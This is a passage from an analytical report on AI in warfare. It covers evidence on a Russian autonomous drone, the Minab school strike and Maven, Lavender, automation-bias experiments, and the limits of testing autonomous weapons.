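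Kateryna Bondar, who studies Russian drones at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports this judgement on the condition that the findings hold up.

### How good is the evidence?

The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for robotics and similar projects. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say this let them view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and read code showing which kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

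The case for autonomous targeting rests mainly on the code, because the hardware has other possible explanations. A missing antenna makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but a drone can follow a programmed route without a pilot and without choosing a target. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which carries a fuller version of Kramer's report, argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. That seems hasty, because matching a camera view to stored terrain images also takes computing power, and UNITED24 Media quotes an analyst who says the V2U uses the same module for terminal guidance.

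Only the Ukrainian side has described that code, and it has an obvious interest in the story because it is at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Still, the account is specific, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Code for recognising propane tanks also seems to have little use on a drone without a pilot unless someone meant the drone to aim at them. The finding is probably right, though an outside laboratory with access to the module could make it much more certain.

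### What killed three people

The drone flew into a building before it reached whatever the software was aiming at, so the failure was one of navigation. A drone with a programmed route and no recognition software could have hit the same wall, and so could a human pilot with a poor picture. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software mistook three people for a target.

It is unclear whether the software had selected a tank when the drone crashed. Kramer's "most likely" appears to be an inference from what the software was trained to recognise, and none of the reports mentions a recording of the flight. Describing the case as a killing by a machine that chose its victims, as some headlines nearly did, merges two separate causes.

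The lack of a link did matter, because nobody was watching through the camera who could turn the drone away when people came into view. Better navigation might not have made the attack less deadly, since a strike on full propane tanks might have killed more people than hitting the wall did.

People chose to send the drone to a petrol station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, for reasons that remain unclear. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. If this one had no military use, the attack was unlawful before the software selected a target.

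### Does the drone fit the UN characterisation?

If the code did what investigators say, the drone could identify, select and engage a target by itself, so it would fit the CCW experts' characterisation of an autonomous weapon. Loading the target class "propane tank" beforehand does not change that.

The best objection is that the operators had narrowed the search to one petrol station. This matters because the chair, in the United Nations transcript, distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group. If a planner had marked the tanks at this station on a satellite photograph, someone could argue that the planner had chosen a specific group and left the software only the aiming. If the planner merely assumed that a petrol station would have tanks, the software was choosing from a class.

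No public evidence shows whether a planner marked the propane tanks beforehand or the software chose them. But the test depends on what the software can do, and marking the tanks wouldn't remove its ability to pick them out by itself. The Molniya therefore probably qualifies either way, even though it hit a wall. Under the Pentagon's test, which depends on intended use, the same drone could count as semi-autonomous if a planner had marked the tanks.

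### A computer for a few hundred dollars

Russia began flying AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026, after months of tests with the V2U, which it had used in combat since February 2025. The V2U may be the clearer example of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, according to the CSIS study that traces the Molniya's origins. Bondar adds that V2Us have flown through jammed areas, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. But Antena 3 reports that some V2U tests covered only terminal guidance, so knowing that a drone was a V2U isn't enough to tell whether the drone or an operator chose the target.

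Ukrainian investigators have reported finding Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer in four families of Russian weapons, according to Tom's Hardware: the Molniya, the V2U, an upgraded Shahed attack drone known as the MS001, and the S-71M cruise missile. The computer starts at $249. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely, and the company says it cannot track every unit after the sale. The Insider reports that the module in the cruise missile dated from March 2025, when broad Western export restrictions on Russia were already in force.

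Governments can track sales of large AI chips for data centres fairly closely, but they will find it much harder to keep a determined army from getting a computer that students buy for robotics projects. The computer is also a poor warning sign, because it looks the same whether it runs navigation, terminal guidance or autonomous targeting.

People in Zaporizhzhia have defended themselves with cheap materials. They have hung roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that the tanks no longer look like the ones in the training images. This may work for a while, but Minaiev told reporters that the Russians are looking for the system's errors and will correct them.

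### Ukraine's own tests, and an older case in Libya

Ukraine has also used autonomous weapons, according to Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He described a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about 2024, in which ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes and then switched to a mode called "Terminator". In this mode, they attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. Nobody could see their video or intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which summarises a *New Scientist* report.

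No video of the attack exists. The later inspection could show that soldiers had died there, but not what the software had recognised or whether any of the men was wounded or trying to surrender when a drone reached him. Aero Center's director said that an operator always orders the company's final strikes. That statement is compatible with the account of the test if the test was a single exception. 24 Kanal reports that it was, because Ukrainian rules require a person to take the final decision.

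Fedorov told *The New York Times* in July 2026 that Ukraine had since tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. This seems to conflict with a strict rule that a person must confirm every target. The ministry may have exempted tests, or it may already be loosening the rule, since Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing that with manufacturers.

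Journalists sometimes trace the first autonomous attack to Libya in 2020, where fighters used the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter. A UN panel wrote about the episode in March 2021. *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (newstes.ru, 2021), summarising Reuters, presents it as the first attack by autonomous drones. Glavcom says only that the panel suggested autonomous use was possible, and that nobody confirmed a death. Glavcom's more cautious account is better, because a drone that can attack without a data link can also be flown by an operator, and the panel did not establish which had happened.

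### How common are they at the end of 2026?

Public evidence suggests that camera-guided drones that select their own targets are still rare in combat, unlike missile-defence guns and radar-hunting munitions. Meduza wrote in August that Russia and Ukraine had until then used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance. Ukraine builds millions of attack drones a year, but the known autonomous attacks amount to a few series of tests and some use of the V2U. Anthony King, a war researcher at the University of Exeter, told *New Scientist* that human control remains more effective at this stage of the war, which may partly explain why such attacks are rare.

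Reports from outside Ukraine are less specific. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, mentions weapons with autonomous capabilities in Sudan and the Middle East, with varying degrees of human oversight. It does not establish that any of them has attacked without a person choosing the target.

The true number could be much higher. UNIAN's *Ми створили монстра*, which summarises another *New York Times* report, says Ukraine's Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025. Software on such drones can now fly them to the attack area, recognise targets and follow them up to the final strike. When a drone can do all this, the pilot's main remaining task is to approve the target, and an army could remove that step without any outwardly visible change.

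Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. The wreckage doesn't show whether an operator approved the strike, and the explosion often destroys the computer that might have recorded the approval. A drone without a radio link sends back no video. Manufacturers benefit from exaggerating what their software can do, while an army accused of an unlawful strike benefits from saying that a person was in charge, or from saying nothing.

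The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the module was unencrypted. If Russia encrypts future modules, investigators may recover the same camera and computer but still be unable to tell what the software was designed to detect.

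## Does a human who approves an AI system's targets catch its mistakes?

In a human-machine team, an officer approves each strike and is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Much of the case for such teams depends on whether officers actually catch them. The evidence so far is discouraging, although it suggests fairly specific causes.

### Why people approve wrong targets

Psychologists found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in simulated cockpits long before armies had targeting software. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events.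 When the gauges contradicted the aid, about two thirds of the students using it followed its advice.

If software has been right about 95 targets in a row, a careful check of the 96th will probably find no mistake, so a busy reviewer learns to skip it, and not simply out of laziness. Reviewers can therefore become less likely to catch the software's remaining mistakes as it gets more accurate.

Time pressure makes the problem worse because accepting a target is much faster than checking it. An officer with 200 targets to clear before dawn doesn't have time to check them all properly.

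Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can miss an error if everything on the screen comes from the same source. Suppose three people check each target, and each misses 20% of errors. If they use separate evidence and their misses are unrelated, an error gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. But if all three read the same wrong database entry and have nothing to compare it with, the second and third reviewers will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

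### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies mainly on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They say that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

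The number of dead is uncertain. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has the best-documented count because it identifies victims by name. It has named 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates between 157 and 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. News reports disagree about the figure from Iranian state media. The Associated Press gives it as 168 dead in total, but CNN gives it as 168 children and 14 adults. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that Iranian authorities told *The New York Times* that at least 175 people had died.

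The Pentagon's report was still secret in October. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Anyone can check the satellite pictures of the school, but nearly everything known about decisions inside Central Command, which carried out the strike, comes from anonymous officials. Some of them may want to shift blame onto other offices or onto software.

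### From a naval base to a target list

The school building had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Sometime from 2013 to 2016, a wall went up between the school and the compound, according to an Amnesty analysis of satellite images that Military Times cites. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and used social media.

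The American target record still described the site as a military facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in a digital tool, but officials said the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. This database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its more automated replacement is years behind schedule, and US government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

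The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. A picture from 2019 would have been taken after the wall, the pitch and the painted playground appeared, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Unless the image was poor, someone who used it to check whether the building was still a barracks should have had doubts. It seems more likely that people accepted the existing label without checking it.

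Analysts tried to update the target records before the war. They started with mobile and more threatening targets and left many fixed sites largely unverified, according to a CNN report cited by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but it protects civilians poorly because the use of a fixed site can change.

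The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and staff then had to finish more than 1,000 targets within days. The collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the attack left them even less time, according to the New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's findings. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes, officials told Bloomberg. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

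The Pentagon had cut staff from its civilian-harm teams, the people most likely to ask about a school. These teams used to help compile "no-strike" lists of protected sites, report where civilians were concentrated and suggest smaller weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). The remaining members of Central Command's team did not review the Minab site, although such reviews, while optional, had become routine. Officials say commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning.

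A full team might not have saved the school, but the chances seem decent, because the team's job included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and this school was easy to find online. However, Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts stopped the work of updating it.

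Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg's sources could not explain why. The expectation may have been natural, since a program that combines so many sources of data seems like it should notice when two of them disagree. But the intelligence goes unchecked if analysts rely on the software to check it while the software's maker relies on the analysts.

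Lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders normally review a target before a strike. According to The New Indian Express, investigators found that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout this review. Even conscientious reviewers could have missed the error, because they were checking a proposal to bomb a naval facility against a record that listed the site as one.

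### Did the software warn them?

CNN's sources give a partly different account. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that databases did carry warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the databases as MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS.

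If this is right, automation bias explains less of the disaster than Bloomberg's account suggests. A commander who overrides a correct warning trusts the machine too little, at least on that point. Time pressure fits both accounts, because it encourages people to accept a proposed target and to dismiss a warning that would delay the attack.

Both accounts can be true. Senior commanders may have known that many records were old, while staff further down saw a tidy list in Maven and assumed that a person or a machine had checked it. When hundreds of records carry the same warning, an officer also can't easily use it to work out which building is now a school. Without the Pentagon's report, it is impossible to say who saw which warning.

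Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission says the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and that US forces failed to verify this adequately. If such intelligence existed, planners had a specific reason to attack the site, and a neglected database is only part of the explanation.

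### People and data, or AI?

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises.

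Several others also blame people and data. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs.

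The error began with people, who recorded the school's classification and failed to correct it. Nothing published shows that Maven's computer vision mislabelled the school or that any program decided to attack it. Armies that kept paper files have made the same mistake.

But this doesn't excuse how the military used the software. Maven helped staff process far more targets in the time they had, and a wrong record does more damage when it passes quickly to people who have little time to question it. Some of those people also relied on Maven for a check that nobody had set it up to make. Palantir's contract may settle each party's obligations, but the interface could still have shown the age of the intelligence prominently beside every target.

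### Lavender in Gaza

In Minab, the human-machine team had the wrong information about a building. The Israeli system Lavender reportedly identified people as targets, and reviewers had even less information to judge by.

Yuval Abraham described the system in *'Lavender': The AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), published by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for those characteristics in everyone else, and scored each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise the score.

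Officers then set the minimum score for someone to count as a target. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people.

Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles.

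Checking that a target is male catches very few of the errors that the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Nearly all of them would pass this check. A reviewer would have needed to find out who was carrying the phone that week, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

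The 90% figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Some sources said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom these sources did not regard as militants. If the people checking the sample used a similarly loose definition of "militant", the true error rate was above 10%.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

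The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has published an audit of the system. Still, the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 public talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described machine-learning tools that start from known members of a group and find the rest, although he too said that people made the final decisions. Some such scoring tool therefore seems likely to exist. The only evidence for the 20-second reviews is the officers' word, and practice may have varied between units.

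### How many mistakes get past the reviewer?

An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of the human review. Suppose software searches an area with 10,000 objects, such as vehicles and buildings, of which 500 are valid targets. It correctly flags 450 of the valid targets (90%) and wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500 objects (5%).

The software therefore nominates 450 real targets and 475 of the 9,500 harmless objects, or 5%. It has classified almost 95% of all the objects correctly, but more than half of its 925 nominations are wrong. Harmless objects outnumber targets by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false nominations.

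In this example, two reviewers each check the list. One rejects 80% of the wrong nominations and the other rejects 20%. To keep the sums simple, we assume neither rejects a real target.

| | Reviewer who rejects 80% of the errors | Reviewer who rejects 20% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets approved | 450 | 450 |
| Wrong targets approved | 95 | 380 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 17% | 46% |

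Both armies have a human in the loop and could truthfully say that a person approved every strike. But the weaker reviewer approves 285 more strikes on wrong targets than the better one. Even the better reviewer approves 95, which few people would consider acceptable if the targets were houses.

One person who spends 20 seconds on each nomination can review all 925 in about 5 hours. At 10 minutes each, the review takes about 154 hours of work, enough to occupy 13 people for a 12-hour day. An army that bought the software to save staff will be tempted to choose the faster review. For a list of 37,000 names, as in the reports about Lavender, the review would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name and 6,200 hours at 10 minutes.

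More time helps if the reviewer can use it to get a recent picture, search for the address or call someone who knows the area. A reviewer with ten minutes but only the target record for Minab would still have read the same wrong classification.

The share of wrong nominations also depends on where the software is used. If only 1% of the objects are valid targets, as might happen in a town, the same software nominates 90 real targets and 495 wrong ones, so about 85% of the list is wrong. In a test on a range full of tanks, that share would be far lower. To know how much review it needs, an army has to measure the software's errors in the kind of place where it will fight.

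### Experiments on human review

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change an answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

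People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident the participants were, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the figures can't be applied to a targeting cell. But the pattern is worrying for an army that gives thousands of soldiers a short course on a new system.

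*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, used a simulated drone mission to make the stakes feel serious. Participants briefly saw pictures labelled as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its label and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decision. They did not know that the robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their final choices were right only about half the time.

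Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists examine breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, accuracy dropped from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

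*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments, few of them military. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving a target does.

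In the experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it when it was right. Maven would belong in the first group based on the Pentagon's old figures, which showed that analysts were much more accurate than the software. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so some targeting tasks have probably moved into the second group. For those tasks, the argument for a human approver has to rest more on law, responsibility, and context that the software lacks, such as who lives in a house.

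Military trials since then have mostly measured speed and the quality of plans. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which crews solved simulated battle-management problems with and without AI tools. After one of them, Major General Robert Claude said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten possible plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans were workable.

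Software did better in a later DASH experiment. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the solutions people produced, which typically took them 19 minutes. This is strong evidence that people under pressure make poor plans, but weaker evidence that the average product makes good ones, because the 97% figure is for the best product.

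Neither result shows how often an operator approves a bad plan. The Air Force compared people with software, but the safety of a human-machine team depends on whether the person catches the software's mistakes. Ten plans in eight seconds also give the operator more to check than three plans in 16 minutes, and a bad plan among nine good ones may be particularly easy to miss.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

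Making people think before they see the machine's answer is one of the remedies for over-reliance with the best experimental support. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but they did not eliminate it, and participants disliked the designs that helped them most. Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most of them still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. An army that adopts this remedy should therefore record the first judgement and have someone review any change.

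Holding people responsible for the right thing also helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for other things, such as their response time. Before the attack on Iran, commanders were under pressure to deliver a long list of targets quickly, which resembles being held accountable for response time.

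Training works better if trainees see the system fail. In a small experiment reported in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis later. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that deeper knowledge of AI also helps, but they compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than testing a training course.

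There is only weak evidence that AI explanations and confidence scores help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A confidence score also would not have helped in Minab if it measured how well the site matched an incorrect record.

A separate source of information is the most promising remedy for errors like the one at Minab. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This check would very probably have flagged the Minab school, which had its own website. But nobody has published how many false alarms it would produce, and an officer who receives hundreds may start to dismiss them all, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence.

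Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule it out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but judging the tool would require knowing how many errors it missed. It could also make staff more likely to assume that Maven will do the checking, since they now have better reason to.

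The Pentagon also restored a handful of the civilian-harm posts at Central Command to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News. No controlled study shows how many wrong strikes such a team prevents. But its members look for civilians and do not have to fill a target list, so they ask a different question and, if they have time, examine different evidence.

An army could test all of these measures fairly cheaply. During an exercise, it could slip known errors into the target lists, including a few former barracks that are now schools, and count how many the reviewers catch when they have 20 seconds and when they have ten minutes.

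## What can go wrong when no human chooses the target?

A reviewer in a human-machine team may miss a mistake but has a chance to catch it. With an autonomous weapon, nobody checks the target between the software's match and the strike, so a problem the designers and users didn't foresee can affect the attack without anyone catching it. Wood and colleagues think most of the technical worries about such weapons stem from their brittleness. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a brittle system can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

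### Unfamiliar conditions

If nearly all of a neural network's training images show clean trucks on dry roads, nobody can be sure how it will label a truck under snow, or one whose crew has welded a cage over the roof to stop drones. The network will still produce a score, but that score may be too low, so that the weapon misses the truck, or a snow-covered bus may get a high one. A high score offers little assurance because it does not show whether the training images covered this kind of scene.

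The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was trained on more than 800,000 image frames, according to its publicity. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make just over nine hours of film at cinema speed, and doubt that it is enough for a weapon that kills vehicle crews. They admit that the engineers probably chose the frames with care. The total alone is weak evidence either way, since 80,000 pictures from ten countries in all weathers may be more useful than 800,000 from one test range in one summer.

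### Decoys and disguises

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. The ICRC lists several reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, including hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), deception and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's own systems.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot without its software detecting them. Engineers had spent days training the software on the same Marines walking around. Two somersaulted towards the robot, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. A human guard would have noticed the box moving, but the software had been trained on people walking and didn't recognise the Marines when they moved or looked different.

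Decoys can also draw fire. Inflatable tanks are an old and fairly harmless way to make an enemy waste drones, but a decoy radar beside a clinic is much worse because it may draw in a Harpy. Decoys fool people too, but a pilot who has wasted two drones on inflatable tanks will probably look harder at the third tank. A weapon with fixed software can keep attacking the same kind of decoy until engineers update it.

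### What the sensor can't show

The law protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a Red Cross legal adviser argues that current technology cannot interpret the contextual signals of injury or surrender as a person can. Some signals are visible, such as raised hands or a white flag, but others are harder to detect. A thermal camera shows much the same warm shape in a trench whether the man there is asleep, badly wounded or aiming a rifle.

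Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones by signalling to the camera. This works when an operator sees the signal and understands it. For it to work with an autonomous drone, the engineers would have had to anticipate the gesture, train the software to recognise it, and program the drone to break off its attack in response.

Attacking only military equipment removes much of this problem, but not all of it. A crew may have abandoned its tank, and villagers may be stripping it for parts. A charity may be delivering flour in a retired army truck. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature works well for warships. But whether an army truck is a safe target depends on how long the weapon searches and how many such trucks civilians now own, and a better camera would not reveal either.

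### No recall after contact is lost

Some weapons switch to autonomous targeting when the radio link fails, which Wood and colleagues describe as a fail-safe for completing the mission. This makes military sense under jamming, but for civilians it is the opposite of a fail-safe, because the software starts choosing targets just when nobody can overrule it.

Armies can limit the damage in advance. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US government working paper for the CCW experts, cites mechanisms that destroy or disarm a weapon after a set time. It also cites a Pentagon policy that requires a weapon to stop or seek new instructions from its operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time.

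Stopping is the safer of these two options because asking for instructions requires the link that jamming has cut. A timer limits how long a weapon can search for targets, but it doesn't protect people near a target that the weapon attacks before time runs out.

### Why 3,000 clean tests may not be enough

Suppose an army will field a weapon only if it attacks the wrong thing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. How many tests would show that?

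Call the true error rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The army wants this chance to be no more than 5% for a weapon that only just misses the standard, with *p* = 0.001:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without an error would therefore let the army claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one error, the army would need about 4,700 trials to make the same claim. Good weapons will often fail the error-free test: one that errs once in 3,000 uses, a third of the allowed rate, still has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials.

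This is expensive, but a rich army could afford it for an important weapon. Making the trials representative is much harder. If smoke covers the target in 60 of the 3,000 trials and the weapon makes no errors in those 60, they show only that its error rate in smoke is below about 5%. A weapon with a true error rate of 3% in smoke would still have about a one in six chance of passing all 60.

Smoke was rare on the test range, so it barely affected the average error rate. An enemy who learns that it confuses the weapon can make smoke every day, and the weapon will then err 30 times as often as its standard allows. Testing a car is easier in this respect because no one changes the weather to make the car crash.

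Simulations can run millions of trials cheaply and are good for finding failures, but they contain only the smoke, decoys and behaviour that programmers thought to include. Updates also make old test results less reliable. If engineers retrain the network after the enemy changes its camouflage, the 3,000 trials were done on a version of the weapon that the army no longer uses.

Governments have at least accepted realistic testing in principle. The US statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) called for legal reviews to draw on realistic tests and an understanding of a weapon's effects in different operational contexts. The ICRC praised the experts' draft of summer 2026 for requiring tests in realistic and variable environments. In September, however, the United States and Russia had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from the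 text, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an IANS summary of *Washington Post* reporting.

### A thousand weapons with one flaw

An error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, the army should expect about 10 wrong attacks. But if all the weapons run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the day's conditions trigger its only flaw in all of them at once, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 wrong attacks and a 99% chance of none.

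| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | Less than 1 in 500 | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 go wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

Both cases average the same number of errors, but when the drones err independently, a commander can plan for about 10 a day. With the shared flaw, the army may go for months without trouble and then attack 1,000 wrong targets in one morning. Real fleets fall between these extremes, because each drone also sees its own scene from its own angle.

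Ordinary testing is bad at finding shared flaws. If whatever triggers the flaw never occurs on the test range, the software passes all 3,000 trials, and another 3,000 on the same range would add almost nothing. Human crews share training and orders, so their mistakes are not independent either, but they differ enough that one crew may hesitate and radio the others.

Installing several programs written by different teams helps an army less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Teams presumably find the same parts of a problem hard, and teams building target recognition may also buy the same training images.

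Launching in small batches is a better precaution because someone can check what the first ten weapons hit before sending more, but it gives up some of the advantage of having 1,000.

Swarms, in which the weapons coordinate with one another, make prediction even harder. The ICRC warns that designers may be able to predict a complex swarm's behavior only as probabilities. It doubts that a commander could limit such a swarm's effects as the law requires.

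### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries that the US Army had sent to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard. That 1970s system was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, which was much less crowded than the sky over Iraq.

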